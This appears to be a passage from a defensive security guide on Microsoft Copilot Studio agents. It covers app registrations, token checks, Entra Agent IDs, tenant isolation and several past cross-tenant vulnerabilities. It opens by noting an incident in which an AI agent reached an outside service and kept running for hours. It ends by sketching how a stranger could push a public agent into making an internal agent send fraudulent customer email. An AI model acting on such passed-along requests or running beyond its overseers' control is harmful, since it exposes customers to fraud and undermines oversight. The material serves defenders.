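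Alder should log the messages it sends and the requests it refuses, and review them together, since a secret split across several requests may not be visible in any one of them. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent. Mediafax reports that in OpenAI's September incident, monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because, according to Business Standard, it didn't stop automatically as expected and staff were unsure whether they should stop it.

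## Single-tenant and multitenant app registration

When two customers' agents call from the same Microsoft address, Alder's firewall can't distinguish them. Their access tokens differ, because each token contains identifiers for the caller and the issuing authority. An agent's app registration determines which Entra directories can issue tokens for it.

A single-tenant app registration works only in its home tenant, the one where it was created. A multitenant registration can also work in any other tenant that has a service principal for it. Entra lists the two options under "Supported account types", as accounts in "this organizational directory only" or in "any organizational directory".

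### How a bot proves its identity

Copilot Studio handles tokens for its agents, so the exchange is easier to follow in a bot that a company writes itself. Suppose Alder's developers write a parcel bot, run it on their own server and connect it to Teams through Azure Bot Service. An employee asks where parcel 88120 is. Teams passes the question to the bot, which looks up the answer.

The bot needs a token before it can reply. According to Microsoft, it requests one by sending its application ID and password to Microsoft's login service. The request also specifies the service the bot wants to call, in this case the Bot Connector, which carries messages between bots and channels, and an Entra directory, which acts as the authority. If the authority finds the application and the password is correct, it returns a token, which lasts an hour in Microsoft's example.

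The authority signs each token with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If a thief changes the expiry time in a stolen token, the signature no longer matches.

The bot attaches the token to its reply. The connector checks that Microsoft's login service issued the token, that it hasn't expired and that it belongs to the bot that sent the reply. No person has to sign in for this.

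The employee's question also came with a token, this time one that the connector had signed. The bot has to check it before it acts on the message:

| Field | Required value | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Matches one of the connector's published keys | Forged or altered tokens |
| Issuer | api.botframework.com | Tokens from other authorities |
| Audience | The parcel bot's application ID | Tokens meant for other bots |
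| Validity period | Includes the current time, give or take five minutes | Expired tokens |
| Service address | Same as the reply address in the message | Messages with a false reply address |

Microsoft stresses the signature and audience checks. Without the audience check, the parcel bot would accept a genuine token that the connector had issued for somebody else's bot. The service address also needs checking because the bot attaches its own token to each reply, and a false address could send that token to an attacker. Microsoft's software kit performs all these checks automatically, but developers who write their own code have to add each one.

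The table has no check on the customer's tenant, because the audience already identifies one bot. Other services need a tenant check. If Alder built a web service for delivery dates and registered it as multitenant, Entra could issue tokens for it in other organisations' tenants. Those tokens would have valid signatures and the right audience, so the service would have to compare the tenant identifier in each token with a list of tenants it accepts. Developers have sometimes left out this step.

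### Asking the wrong directory

If the parcel bot has a multitenant registration, it requests its token from botframework.com, a shared directory that Microsoft runs for bots. That directory can issue the token because the registration is valid outside Alder's tenant. The token's issuer field contains the shared directory's identifier, not Alder's.

If the bot has a single-tenant registration, only Alder's tenant can issue its tokens. A token request to the shared botframework.com directory fails with error AADSTS700016, "Application with identifier 'xxx' was not found in the directory 'Bot Framework'". The developers replace botframework.com in the request with Alder's tenant ID and keep the application ID and password. The bot then gets its token, and the connector delivers the reply.

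| Registration | Directory in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multitenant | botframework.com | Token issued |
| Single-tenant | botframework.com | Refused with AADSTS700016 |
| Single-tenant | Alder's tenant | Token issued |

The error message is easy to misread, because the application does exist in another directory and its password is correct. The bot still receives questions, which come with the connector's token, but staff would never see an answer.

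Microsoft traces the error partly to BotFrameworkAdapter, an older component of its software kit that always calls the shared directory and can't work with a single-tenant bot. Its replacement, CloudAdapter, works if the developer sets the registration type, but a missing setting can cause the same error. According to code notes for version 4.23.0 of the kit, reproduced by the software-security company Socket, single-tenant bots require a tenant ID, and botframework.com is the default if the developer doesn't supply one. Microsoft now recommends moving to its newer Microsoft 365 Agents SDK.

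### What single-tenant registration does not restrict

Single-tenant registration limits where an agent's identity is valid, but not who may chat with the agent or what its connectors may do. People outside the company may therefore be able to use a single-tenant agent.

If Alder put a single-tenant agent on its public website with "No Authentication", anyone could ask it questions. The agent would still use a token from Alder's tenant to identify itself to the channel. Microsoft says the bot's identity type doesn't affect user sign-in, which is a separate exchange. Copilot Studio has a separate setting, called multitenant mode, for access by other organisations' users.

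When a company writes its own bot, developers may use one app registration both for the bot and for its users' sign-in. The account-type setting then also restricts which organisations' users can sign in. With two registrations, developers can choose the bot's account type without affecting who can sign in.

The registration type also doesn't affect whose login the agent's database tool uses or what that login can read. Tenant isolation, another separate setting, covers connections between tenants.

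### The end of new multitenant bots

Microsoft stopped supporting the creation of multitenant bots after 31 July 2025. Developers now choose between a single-tenant registration and a user-assigned managed identity, for which Azure manages the credentials. A bot keeps the same application ID from creation to deletion, and its owner can't reuse that ID for another bot.

At least one developer seems to have created multitenant bots after the deadline. In *Authorization denied error for multi-tenant bot*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Babar (2026) reported that bots created in September 2025 worked at first but could no longer send messages by March 2026. The receiving service refused the bots even though they still obtained tokens. Nobody from Microsoft confirmed the cause, so the report doesn't show that Microsoft has begun to block such bots.

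Copilot Studio has also stopped creating multitenant registrations. Microsoft's *Migrate agents that use Bot Framework skills to single-tenant app registrations* attributes the change to the Secure Future Initiative, the company's security programme, and explains that many customers don't allow multitenant registrations in their tenants. New agents received single-tenant registrations with federated identity credentials until 2026, when Entra Agent IDs began to replace these registrations.

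A password or certificate key works for anyone who has a copy. With a federated credential, Alder has no password to store, renew or lose. The credential is an entry on the registration that specifies an outside identity for Entra to trust. When the help-desk agent needs a token, Copilot Studio's service first obtains a short-lived token for its own identity and presents it to Entra. If that token's issuer and subject match the entry, Entra issues the agent's token.

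Certificates remained for a time after federated credentials were introduced. *Understanding Copilot Studio Agents App Registration* reported that in January 2025 each agent's registration had two federated credentials and three certificates. The certificates were identical on every registration, and the guide questioned whether they were still necessary.

### Are the older registrations a risk?

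Microsoft tells customers that multitenant registrations on existing agents pose no security risk, which seems odd given that it decided to stop creating new ones under a security programme.

The best support for the assurance is that Copilot Studio gives these registrations no permissions, so their tokens can't be used to access customer data. Microsoft says the registrations are used only to secure calls between Copilot Studio and Azure Bot Service.

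According to Microsoft, anyone with the Global Administrator, Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator role can add a password or certificate to any registration in the tenant. A registration's owners can do the same for that registration. Copilot Studio makes an agent's owner an owner of the agent's registration, unless the customer has asked Microsoft support to turn this off. At Alder, the employee who built the help-desk agent could therefore add a password to its registration and use it to request tokens outside Copilot Studio.

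Even without permissions, those tokens might let the employee send messages as the agent. Microsoft warns bot developers that anyone with a bot's token can act on the bot's behalf. An administrator could also grant the registration permissions that Copilot Studio never gave it, which would make any added password much more valuable.

All of this also applies to a single-tenant registration, since administrators and owners can add credentials to it too. A multitenant registration also allows the identity to be used in another tenant, but only if that tenant has a service principal for Alder's agent and grants it permissions. Few organisations would have any reason to do this.

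The assurance is about right for a registration that nobody has changed, but too strong as a general statement. The decision to stop creating multitenant registrations is also reasonable, because a company can enforce a ban with one rule, whereas exempting harmless registrations means repeatedly checking each one's permissions and credentials.

Alder should check its older agents' registrations for permissions, since there should be none, and for unexpected credentials. If the certificates are still identical across agents, Alder should investigate any that appears on only one registration. Microsoft tells customers not to modify or delete the credentials that agents use, so Alder should find out who added an unfamiliar credential before removing it.

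### Export and import

Microsoft warns that changing a multitenant registration's account type to single-tenant breaks the agent. It doesn't give the reason, but the agent may well keep requesting tokens from the shared directory, as the parcel bot did.

Microsoft had planned to convert existing agents automatically, but dropped the plan after finding that it would break agents that use Bot Framework skills (separate bots that an agent calls for particular jobs). A skill has to accept the agent's token, and a skill built for multitenant callers may reject a token from the agent's home tenant.

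Customers could instead export an agent and import it into a new environment. The import created a second agent with its own single-tenant registration, while the original kept its multitenant one. Alder could then test the copy before moving staff to it.

If the help-desk agent used a skill to check stock levels, Alder would have to prepare the skill first. Microsoft tells the skill's developer to support both registration types so that the old agent keeps working during the change. The developer must also put the skill, or at least its registration, in the same tenant as the agent's registration. If an outside supplier had built the skill and registered it in its own tenant, the skill would need a new registration in Alder's tenant.

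To find the people responsible for an agent, an administrator starts with the registration's manifest, a text file of its settings. Its description field contains the identifiers of the agent and its environment. The administrator then opens that environment, finds the agent in its data tables and reads the owner's name.

The copy has a new application ID, so Alder would also have to update the Teams app and any web pages that refer to the old ID. Copilot Studio now gives every new agent an Entra Agent ID, so an agent imported today would presumably receive that instead of a single-tenant registration.

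### Entra Agent ID

With an Entra Agent ID, the customer can no longer add credentials to an agent's identity. Each Agent ID depends on a blueprint, a parent record that can create agent identities and obtain tokens for them. Copilot Studio adds its blueprint to Alder's tenant when somebody creates the first agent with an Agent ID, and all of Alder's later Copilot Studio agents share that blueprint.

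Microsoft owns this blueprint and authenticates it with federated credentials, so nobody in Alder's tenant can request tokens for the agents under it. The agent's owner becomes its sponsor, and a sponsor has fewer permissions than the owner of an older registration.

| | Multitenant registration | Single-tenant registration | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the identity can be valid | Home tenant and others that add it | Home tenant | Tenant where Copilot Studio created it |
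| Who in the tenant can add credentials | Three administrator roles and owners | Three administrator roles and owners | Nobody |
| Permissions Copilot Studio adds | None | None | Permissions to use connectors |

Under this arrangement, Alder no longer has to worry about its makers' passwords for the agent, but it depends on Microsoft to protect a credential that many customers share. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, warns that a blueprint's credential reaches every tenant that trusts the blueprint.

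Alder also has to keep the blueprint enabled. It appears among the tenant's applications as "Microsoft Copilot Studio agent identity blueprint", and an administrator clearing out unfamiliar entries might disable it. According to KBY Technologies' November 2026 news report *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, people could then no longer create, copy or restore agents, and would get error AADSTS7000112. To stop one agent, an administrator can disable that agent's own identity.

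Other blueprints can also create identities. Microsoft explains that any system with a blueprint in the tenant can add agents to that tenant. *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) describes a forthcoming setting that controls whether ordinary users can create blueprints. It will be on by default, so a company that wants to review new blueprints will have to turn it off.

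Agent IDs also count toward the tenant's limit on directory objects, which include users and devices. Copilot Studio creates an agent ID as soon as someone starts an agent, so an abandoned draft has an identity until someone deletes the draft. The limit is 50,000 objects for a tenant without a verified internet domain and usually 300,000 for a tenant with one. Agent creation fails once the tenant reaches its limit.

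Simform, a software consultancy, points to a gap in sponsorship. If the help-desk agent's builder leaves Alder, the agent keeps running with a former employee as its sponsor. Entra can transfer the role to that person's manager, but only if an administrator has set up an automated task and the directory lists the manager.

### What administrators can see

Administrators can see some of what an agent can do from the connector permissions on its Agent ID. When the builder publishes the help-desk agent, Copilot Studio adds permissions for the agent's connectors to its identity. If she added the whole email connector, the agent gets permission for every operation the connector offers, but if she added only the action that sends a message, it gets permission for just that action. Some connectors don't define separate permissions, so agents that use them get a general permission that tells administrators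 less.

These permissions don't override Alder's data policies, which the connector platform checks again each time the agent makes a call.

The list can be incomplete because it omits custom connectors, MCP servers and tools that call a web interface directly. An agent that looks up parcels through Alder's custom connector would appear to lack that ability. The list also changes only when the agent is published. An administrator who wants to know everything an agent can reach still has to open the agent in Copilot Studio.

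### Conditional Access for agents

Administrators can also apply Conditional Access to Agent IDs. One of Microsoft's templates blocks agents that Entra rates as high-risk. Other templates cover agents that act for a user and agents that run on their own.

When the help-desk agent uses an employee's sign-in to read the database, Alder needs a policy that targets agents acting on someone's behalf. If the agent also runs a nightly check with nobody present, Alder needs another that targets the agent's own identity. In October 2026, Microsoft began a preview in which an agent can have its own user account, with a mailbox and a presence in Teams. According to KBY Technologies, a policy for ordinary users doesn't cover these accounts, so they need a third policy.

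Since all of Alder's Copilot Studio agents share one blueprint, a policy on the blueprint should cover all of them. If Alder wanted to treat its help-desk agent differently from its marketing agent, it would have to select individual identities.

The protection has large gaps. It covers only Copilot Studio agents in Teams and doesn't apply to access by API key. It also doesn't work in tenants that use Security defaults, Entra's basic protections for companies that haven't written their own policies.

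Agent IDs are available to all Entra customers, but these policies cost extra. According to KBY Technologies, they require either Microsoft 365 E7 or a Microsoft Agent 365 licence together with at least Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. Simform puts the list price of Agent 365 at $15 per user per month, which would be $4,500 a month for 300 staff. Alder would pay that even if it had only one agent, because the licence is per user. A company whose agents run mostly on websites would get little for the money until Microsoft extends enforcement beyond Teams.

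A company could use Conditional Access to block every agent identity in its tenant. According to Simform, Microsoft warns that this may lead teams to give their agents ordinary application identities instead, which are harder to recognise as agents.

### Migration to Agent IDs

When Agent IDs became automatic for new agents, customers could at first opt out for a whole environment. KBY Technologies found that Microsoft's pages give conflicting months, May and July, for the end of the opt-out. Either way, a company may still have agents with multitenant registrations, single-tenant registrations and Agent IDs in the same tenant.

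Until the summer, an older agent couldn't switch to an Agent ID. Microsoft told administrators to build a new agent by hand, test it for 10 to 14 days and then retire the old one. They could delete an agent that nobody had used for 30 days. Microsoft advised against rebuilding busy agents, because the new identity would disrupt their channels, connectors and automated workflows.

Microsoft then began a gradual self-service migration on 24 August 2026, according to KBY Technologies, which read a third-party copy of the announcement. Administrators start the migration from the Power Platform admin centre. The announcement recommends moving a small batch of less important agents first, reviewing their sign-in logs and reverting any that fail. It is unclear whether customers must act, since one line of the announcement says no action is required and another section recommends migrating. Microsoft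 plans to move the remaining agents itself in a future update.

Microsoft has said that migrated agents will keep their identifiers and continue to run during the change. The Teams app and web pages could then keep using the same ID, which would avoid most of the work of rebuilding the agents. Microsoft has also said that Bot Framework skills will continue to work. It abandoned the earlier automatic conversion because of skills, so if any of Alder's agents use them, Alder should include one of those agents in its first test batch.

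## How separation between tenants fails and how it is enforced

A service shared by many customers has to check which tenant each request comes from. Applications can omit that check, and the identity platform or the shared machines beneath them can perform it incorrectly. Alder can correct its own applications, but only the provider can repair the platform.

### Applications that accept any tenant

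In early 2023 the cloud-security company Wiz looked for multitenant applications that did not check which tenant a user's token came from. It scanned Azure App Service and Azure Functions, two Microsoft services that run customers' web applications. Both let a developer add a Microsoft login with one click, but that login confirms only that a token is valid. Wiz's *BingBang* reports that about 25% of the multitenant applications it scanned let in users from any tenant. TechTarget puts the number at about 1,300 applications from more than 500 organisations.

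The share is probably lower among multitenant applications in general, because Wiz judged the mistake to be much more common on these two services. Some of the 1,300 may also have been open on purpose. Wiz had to study one application's contents to tell whether it was meant to be open, and probably did not do that for all of them.

That application was Bing Trivia, which controlled content on Microsoft's search engine. The researchers logged in with an account from their own tenant, replaced one film in a list of recommended soundtracks, and saw the change on Bing.com. They could also have added code that ran in Bing users' browsers. When they tested such code on their own account, it obtained a token for that account's Office 365 data, including emails and Teams messages. Several other internal Microsoft applications had the same fault, including a control panel that could send email to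 readers of the MSN newsletter.

Microsoft issued a first fix for Bing Trivia on the day Wiz reported it and fixed the other applications within two months. Microsoft's *Guidance on potential misconfiguration of authorization of multi-tenant applications* (2023) explains that some of the applications should never have been multitenant, while others didn't check authorisation correctly. Microsoft also changed its identity platform, then called Azure Active Directory, to stop issuing tokens to client programs not registered in the tenant they were trying to reach. This covered more than 99% of customers' applications. Developers of multitenant applications still have to decide which users to admit, and Wiz advises switching to single-tenant registration if no outsiders need access.

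The mistake reappeared in 2026 in Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent with access to a customer's servers, logs and source code. The agent streamed its activity live through a hub that required a token, but the hub's registration was multitenant, so an account from any tenant could get a token the hub accepted. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at Enclave, found that a stranger could silently follow another company's conversations with the agent. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the public record of the flaw, CVE-2026-32173, which has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The score reflects a high risk to confidentiality but none to integrity, meaning an eavesdropper could read information but not change it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

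### A token from the wrong tenant

A developer can check every token correctly and still be exposed if the identity platform itself accepts a token from the wrong tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant gave him access to other tenants.

Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains the fault. Microsoft's services use "Actor tokens" to call one another on behalf of users. The calling service wraps a signed Actor token in a second, unsigned token that identifies the user. Azure AD Graph, an old programming interface for managing a tenant's directory, didn't check that both tokens belonged to the same tenant.

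Mollema could therefore have acted as any user in any tenant, except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds, which he couldn't test. This included Global Administrators, who control the whole tenant. Reading a directory this way left no logs in the victim's tenant. Changes usually left logs, but they would have looked like a real administrator's work to anyone who didn't know the signs. Customers had no setting that could prevent the attack, because Actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access, and nobody could revoke the tokens during the 24 hours they were valid.

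Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. In August it also stopped customers from using their own applications' credentials to obtain Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers cannot check this in their own logs, which would have no record of an attacker who only read the directory. SecurityWeek argues that Microsoft's advisory, which told customers they needed to take no action, disguised how serious the threat had been.

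In 2026 attackers did exploit a less serious flaw in another Entra service, Connect Health, which monitors the identity servers that companies run themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026), the flaw dated from 23 July, and nobody detected it until 9 November. Microsoft fixed it ten days later. The attackers read details such as tenants' names, licence tiers and the email addresses of technical contacts, but no passwords or tokens.

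Customers did not have to install any software, but Microsoft told them to warn their technical contacts about phishing, because a fake alert is more convincing if it mentions true details of the company's set-up. Microsoft also published a script that shows administrators which of their details the service could have revealed.

### Requests from inside the provider's network

Someone building a Copilot Studio agent can have it send web requests from Microsoft's servers, so the platform must keep those requests away from Microsoft's internal systems. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how this protection failed in 2024. The platform refused requests to sensitive internal addresses, but an outside website could redirect a request to one of them. This is a form of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker uses a server to reach a system the attacker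 can't contact directly.

Tenable's researchers obtained credentials for the server that ran their agent. These gave them keys to an internal database, which let them read and change its contents. The database's IP rule allowed connections only from Microsoft infrastructure, but it didn't block the agent because the agent ran on that infrastructure. The researchers could also reach other machines on the same internal network.

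Tenable's researchers repeated the test from several tenants and found no other customer's data immediately accessible. But they confirmed that the tenants shared this infrastructure, so an attacker who damaged it could have affected many customers. They didn't establish how far the damage could have spread.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) says that Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June and that Microsoft was still rolling out fixes on 23 July. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* says that Microsoft declared the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, fully mitigated on 6 August. Customers didn't have to do anything.

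Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's hosted database service, ran many customers' queries on shared gateways. Wiz found that a malicious query could take over a gateway and expose a signing key for the whole platform. An attacker could use that key to obtain the main access key of any customer's database. According to The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026), Wiz said this included databases on private networks, because the gateway itself enforced the network restrictions.

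Microsoft blocked the vulnerable entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but did not finish the long-term fix and eliminate the key until July 2026. Microsoft found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. Wiz also believed that an attacker could have changed customers' network settings, although The Hacker News found no indication that Wiz had demonstrated this on another customer's account.

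In ChatGPT, separation failed between accounts rather than between companies' tenants. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security group Check Point Research found that containers belonging to separate accounts shared an internal service. An attacker could use it to pass instructions to an agent in someone else's account and take data from that account. An allowlist of outside destinations might not have stopped this, because the data moved between accounts through OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has since shut down the shared service, a store of software packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

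### What the customer could have prevented

The table covers five of these attacks and shows whether a customer's controls would have stopped each one. For Bing Trivia, the customer is the application's owner, and the firewall and private network are those protecting the application.

| Case | Single-tenant registration | IP firewall | Private network | Who could fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
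| Bing Trivia | Yes | Yes, for unlisted addresses | Yes, with public access off | The application's owner |
| Azure SRE Agent | Only on Microsoft's hub | No | No | Microsoft |
| Entra ID (CVE-2025-55241) | No | No | No | Microsoft |
| Copilot Studio (CVE-2024-38206) | No | No | No | Microsoft |
| Cosmos DB | No | No | No, according to Wiz | Microsoft |

If Alder had made the Bing Trivia mistake in its delivery-date service, it could have corrected the registration in minutes. In the Azure SRE Agent case, only Microsoft could change the registration of its hub, and an eavesdropper connected to the hub without passing through the customer's network.

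The Entra flaw also bypassed everything Alder controls, because the requests went to Azure AD Graph. Alder's IP firewall would still have refused a direct request to Dataverse from an unlisted address, but an attacker acting as a Global Administrator could probably have turned it off. The attacker could also have added credentials to Alder's existing applications and granted those applications new permissions, so they might have gained access through a single-tenant registration.

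In the Copilot Studio case, the attacker needed only an agent in their own tenant. Alder's registration, firewall and subnet apply to Alder's agents, so they wouldn't have affected that agent. The Cosmos DB case is more troubling for a company that has paid for private networking, because a database with no public address can still depend on a gateway that also serves other customers. Private networking still helps against someone on the internet with a stolen password, which is a much more common problem than a stolen platform key.

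Companies that run an agent platform themselves can fix such flaws, but they have to keep track of updates and install them. In 2026 the security company Zafran found that Dify, a platform for building AI applications, let attackers preview files uploaded by other tenants. SecurityWeek reports that users should install version 1.14.2, which contains the fixes. A company that missed this update would still be exposed, whereas all of Microsoft's customers got its repairs without having to do anything.

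When only the provider can fix a flaw, Alder can still reduce the amount of data at risk, for example by deleting old conversation transcripts and not copying customer records into a shared service that doesn't need them.

### Power Platform tenant isolation

People with valid accounts in two tenants can also move data between them without exploiting a flaw. Suppose an employee is about to leave Alder for a competitor, where she already has an account. She builds an automated workflow in Alder's tenant that reads customer files and saves them to the competitor's SharePoint site, signing in there with her new account. Power Platform allows this connection if tenant isolation is off.

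Tenant isolation compares the tenant where someone creates a connection with the tenant of the account they use to sign in to it. Microsoft's *Cross-tenant inbound and outbound restrictions* explains that when isolation is on, Power Platform blocks connections between different tenants, even if the login is valid. The employee's workflow breaks the outbound rule because she created the connection in Alder's tenant and signed in with an account from another tenant.

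The inbound rule covers connections that people create in other tenants with an Alder account. If a thief stole the employee's password and built a workflow in his own tenant to copy her mailbox, the rule would block the workflow's connection. But tenant isolation doesn't affect sign-ins outside Power Platform, so he could still try to open the mailbox in a browser. The departing employee could likewise download the files and upload them to the competitor by hand.

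An administrator can exempt particular tenants in either direction. If Alder adds a supplier to its outbound allowlist, Alder's staff can connect to the supplier's SharePoint with accounts the supplier has given them. The supplier's staff can't build workflows that sign in to Alder's data until Alder also adds an inbound exception.

The allowlist can hold up to 500 rules, and an asterisk stands for all tenants. A company that wants to restrict only outbound connections can use an asterisk for the inbound direction. With an asterisk in both directions, isolation is on but blocks nothing. A company can also make the mistake of filling in the allowlist without turning isolation on. Tenable's *MS.POWERPLATFORM.3.2v1*, a copy of a rule from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends an allowlist but warns that it isn't enforced while isolation is off.

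The isolation rules cover only connectors that use Entra sign-in, such as Outlook and SharePoint. They don't apply to a file-storage service with its own accounts, for which Alder would need a data policy. The Azure DevOps connector is also exempt, because it issues its own tokens after the Entra login. Microsoft recommends restricting it with data policies if a company is worried about its own staff. The rules also don't restrict guests who work inside the tenant that invited them, so a consultant with a guest account at Alder can still connect to Alder's data from within that tenant.

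Blocked users may not realise why they were blocked. Someone building an app sees the message "The data didn't load correctly. Please try again." A workflow that breaks the rules can be saved, but Power Automate marks it "Suspended" and doesn't run it. Existing workflows start to fail about an hour after an administrator changes the rules. Microsoft offers a report, in preview, that shows which other tenants a company's apps and workflows already connect to. Alder should run it before turning isolation on.

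Microsoft's *Enable tenant isolation for Azure AD-based auth connections* says the feature became generally available in May 2023. Microsoft later planned to turn it on for every tenant that hadn't made a choice by 1 February 2026, according to a copy of its notice from itelio. It dropped that plan after customer feedback and support requests. A later notice, copied by blog.tophhie.cloud (2026), says that isolation is on by default only for new tenants from 30 March 2026. Alder's tenant is older, so it stays open to cross-tenant connections until an administrator turns isolation on, which Microsoft highly recommends.

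### Copilot Studio's multitenant mode

Microsoft's multitenant mode, currently in preview, lets a company open its agent to people in other tenants through Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Suppose Alder wants a supplier's warehouse staff to ask its agent about Alder's delivery rules. Alder turns on the mode and exports a small package that points to the agent, and the supplier's administrator installs the package in the supplier's tenant. The agent still runs in Alder's tenant under Alder's data policies, and Alder pays for it.

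Tenant isolation also affects who can use such an agent:

| Multitenant mode | Tenant isolation | Alder's staff | The supplier's staff | Other tenants' staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Yes | No | No |
| On | Off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On | On, with no exceptions | Yes | No | No |
| On | On, with the supplier on the allowlist | Yes | Yes | No |

The table applies to agents in Teams that require a Microsoft sign-in, and outsiders also need the agent's package in their own tenant.

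Microsoft is inconsistent about the last row. It states that multitenant mode is unavailable whenever isolation is on, but says in a more detailed description that tenants on the allowlist can still use the agent. The detailed description is probably right, because Microsoft also suggests using the allowlist to test an agent from a second tenant. If an administrator turns isolation on after Alder has published the agent, Copilot Studio shows a notice and the agent again refuses outsiders.

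The allowlist entry that lets the supplier's staff chat with the agent would also permit connections between the two tenants in apps and workflows. People would still need valid accounts to make those connections, but the inbound rule would no longer block anyone at the supplier who has an Alder login. Alder should find and remove old logins held by the supplier's staff before it adds the entry.

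In multitenant mode, an agent's tools can't use the visitor's own sign-in. A tool that needs a login has to run on the maker's credentials, which give visitors from every company the same access. Microsoft warns that using these credentials can also reveal details of the host's tenant to outsiders, for example through web addresses.

The preview's other limits reduce this risk. Microsoft 365 connectors, custom connectors, agent flows and MCP tools don't work in multitenant mode, so Alder's help-desk agent would lose its parcel lookup and probably its email tool. SharePoint knowledge doesn't work across tenants either, although uploaded files and public websites do. Microsoft may remove some of these limits when the preview ends, so Alder shouldn't treat them as permanent protection.

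Copilot Studio also stops keeping conversation transcripts, to protect the privacy of the visitors' companies. If someone at the supplier tricked the agent into revealing a customer's record, Alder would have no transcript to investigate. A second agent for the supplier, with only the delivery rules and no tools, would be safer. Alder could then leave multitenant mode off for the help-desk agent.

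### Whether isolation covers an agent's connectors

In its security FAQ for Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the product does not support tenant isolation, which seems to contradict its statement that isolation disables multitenant mode.

The two statements appear to cover different kinds of access. The FAQ answers a question about connectors that use Entra sign-in, so it concerns the systems an agent can log in to, while multitenant mode concerns the people who can talk to the agent. If so, tenant isolation can keep a supplier's staff from chatting with Alder's agent but doesn't check whether the agent's SharePoint connector signs in to another company's tenant. Microsoft's main page on isolation supports this reading, because it lists apps and Power Automate workflows, but not agents, as affected.

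The behaviour may have changed since Microsoft wrote the FAQ. The FAQ is out of date on at least one point, since it still says that new agents receive single-tenant registrations. Microsoft's 2026 notice also describes isolation more broadly, as a control on connectors running within a tenant.

Alder can settle the question with a test. An administrator with an account in a second tenant could turn isolation on, add a SharePoint tool to a trial agent and sign in to the tool with the second account. If the tool works, the departing employee could get around the outbound rule by using an agent instead of a workflow. Alder would then need data policies to limit which connectors its agents can use.

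### Tenant restrictions on the company's network

The departing employee could also open Copilot Studio on her office laptop, sign in to a different tenant and paste Alder's customer list into an agent there. None of Alder's agent settings would apply. Tenant restrictions, an Entra feature, can stop her by limiting which organisations' accounts people can use from the company's network or devices.

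In the older version, Alder sends its staff's sign-in traffic through a proxy, which adds a header listing the permitted tenants to each sign-in request. When the employee tries to sign in to the other tenant, Entra reads the header and refuses to issue a token, but her Alder account still works as usual.

This check happens only at sign-in, so it can miss someone who already has a token. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* gives the example of a person who copies an access token from a device in another tenant to a company device. Anonymous access, such as opening a shared SharePoint file without an account, also avoids the sign-in check. Version 2 can block both by requiring authentication when someone tries to access the data. It can work with or without a company proxy, but a company that relies on its proxy to add the header gets only the sign-in check.

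Tenant isolation applies to connections in Power Platform, wherever the user is. Tenant restrictions apply to cloud services that use Entra for sign-in, and Microsoft (2021) noted that administrators couldn't limit them to Power Platform alone. A company may therefore need tenant isolation for an employee's workflow and tenant restrictions for her browser.

Microsoft's restrictions can't control an account that doesn't use Entra, such as a personal ChatGPT or Claude account with its own password. The IP allowlists that OpenAI and Anthropic offer don't help either, because they keep outsiders away from a company's workspace but don't stop its staff from opening personal accounts. Blocking the service's domain would stop that, but it would also block the company's workspace. To allow the workspace and block personal accounts, Alder would need the kind of account header that Global Secure Access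 can add, and an AI service that recognises it.

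## Connected agents and the risks inside the boundary

Tenant isolation and tenant restrictions do not block a connection when both ends belong to Alder. Suppose the marketing team builds an agent that answers the public's product questions, and puts it in the same environment as the help-desk agent. Copilot Studio lets one agent call another as a tool. If the marketing agent calls the help-desk agent, a member of the public may be able to use tools that Alder meant only for its staff.

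### How one agent calls another

Microsoft announced this feature, connected agents, at its Build conference in 2025. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* compares it to writing a piece of code once and calling it wherever it is needed. If the help-desk agent already has a working email tool, the marketing team can use it through that agent instead of setting up another. The called agent can share its tools, knowledge and topics, which are scripted parts of a conversation.

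Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* lists four conditions for connecting one agent to another. Both agents must be in the same environment. The called agent must have a published version, and its setting "Let other agents connect to and use this one" must be on. The person making the connection must own the called agent or have it shared with them.

The marketing agent's model then receives a short description of the help-desk agent and uses it to decide when to call that agent. This description is a separate copy that the marketing agent's maker can edit, so if the help-desk agent's owner later adds a warning to her own description, the marketing agent won't receive it.

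The maker also chooses whether each call includes the conversation so far. If it doesn't, the help-desk agent receives only the task from the marketing agent. This reduces how much of a stranger's text reaches the help-desk agent, but the task may still repeat something the stranger wrote.

A call can go through several layers of agents and tools. In *Using Multi-Agent in Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft training exercise, a sales agent receives a question about customer accounts in Texas. It calls a connected agent, which calls its own child agent (a group of instructions and tools inside a larger agent). The child agent then calls several tools to answer the question.

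### One request through two agents

Suppose Alder publishes the marketing agent on Facebook with "No Authentication". The help-desk agent stays in Teams, and its email tool uses maker credentials, the login of the employee who built it. A visitor on Facebook asks the marketing agent to email one of Alder's customers about new bank details for paying invoices. The marketing agent passes the task to the help-desk agent.

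| Hop | Identity used | Network or tenant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor to marketing agent | None that Alder checks | The IP firewall doesn't check Facebook |
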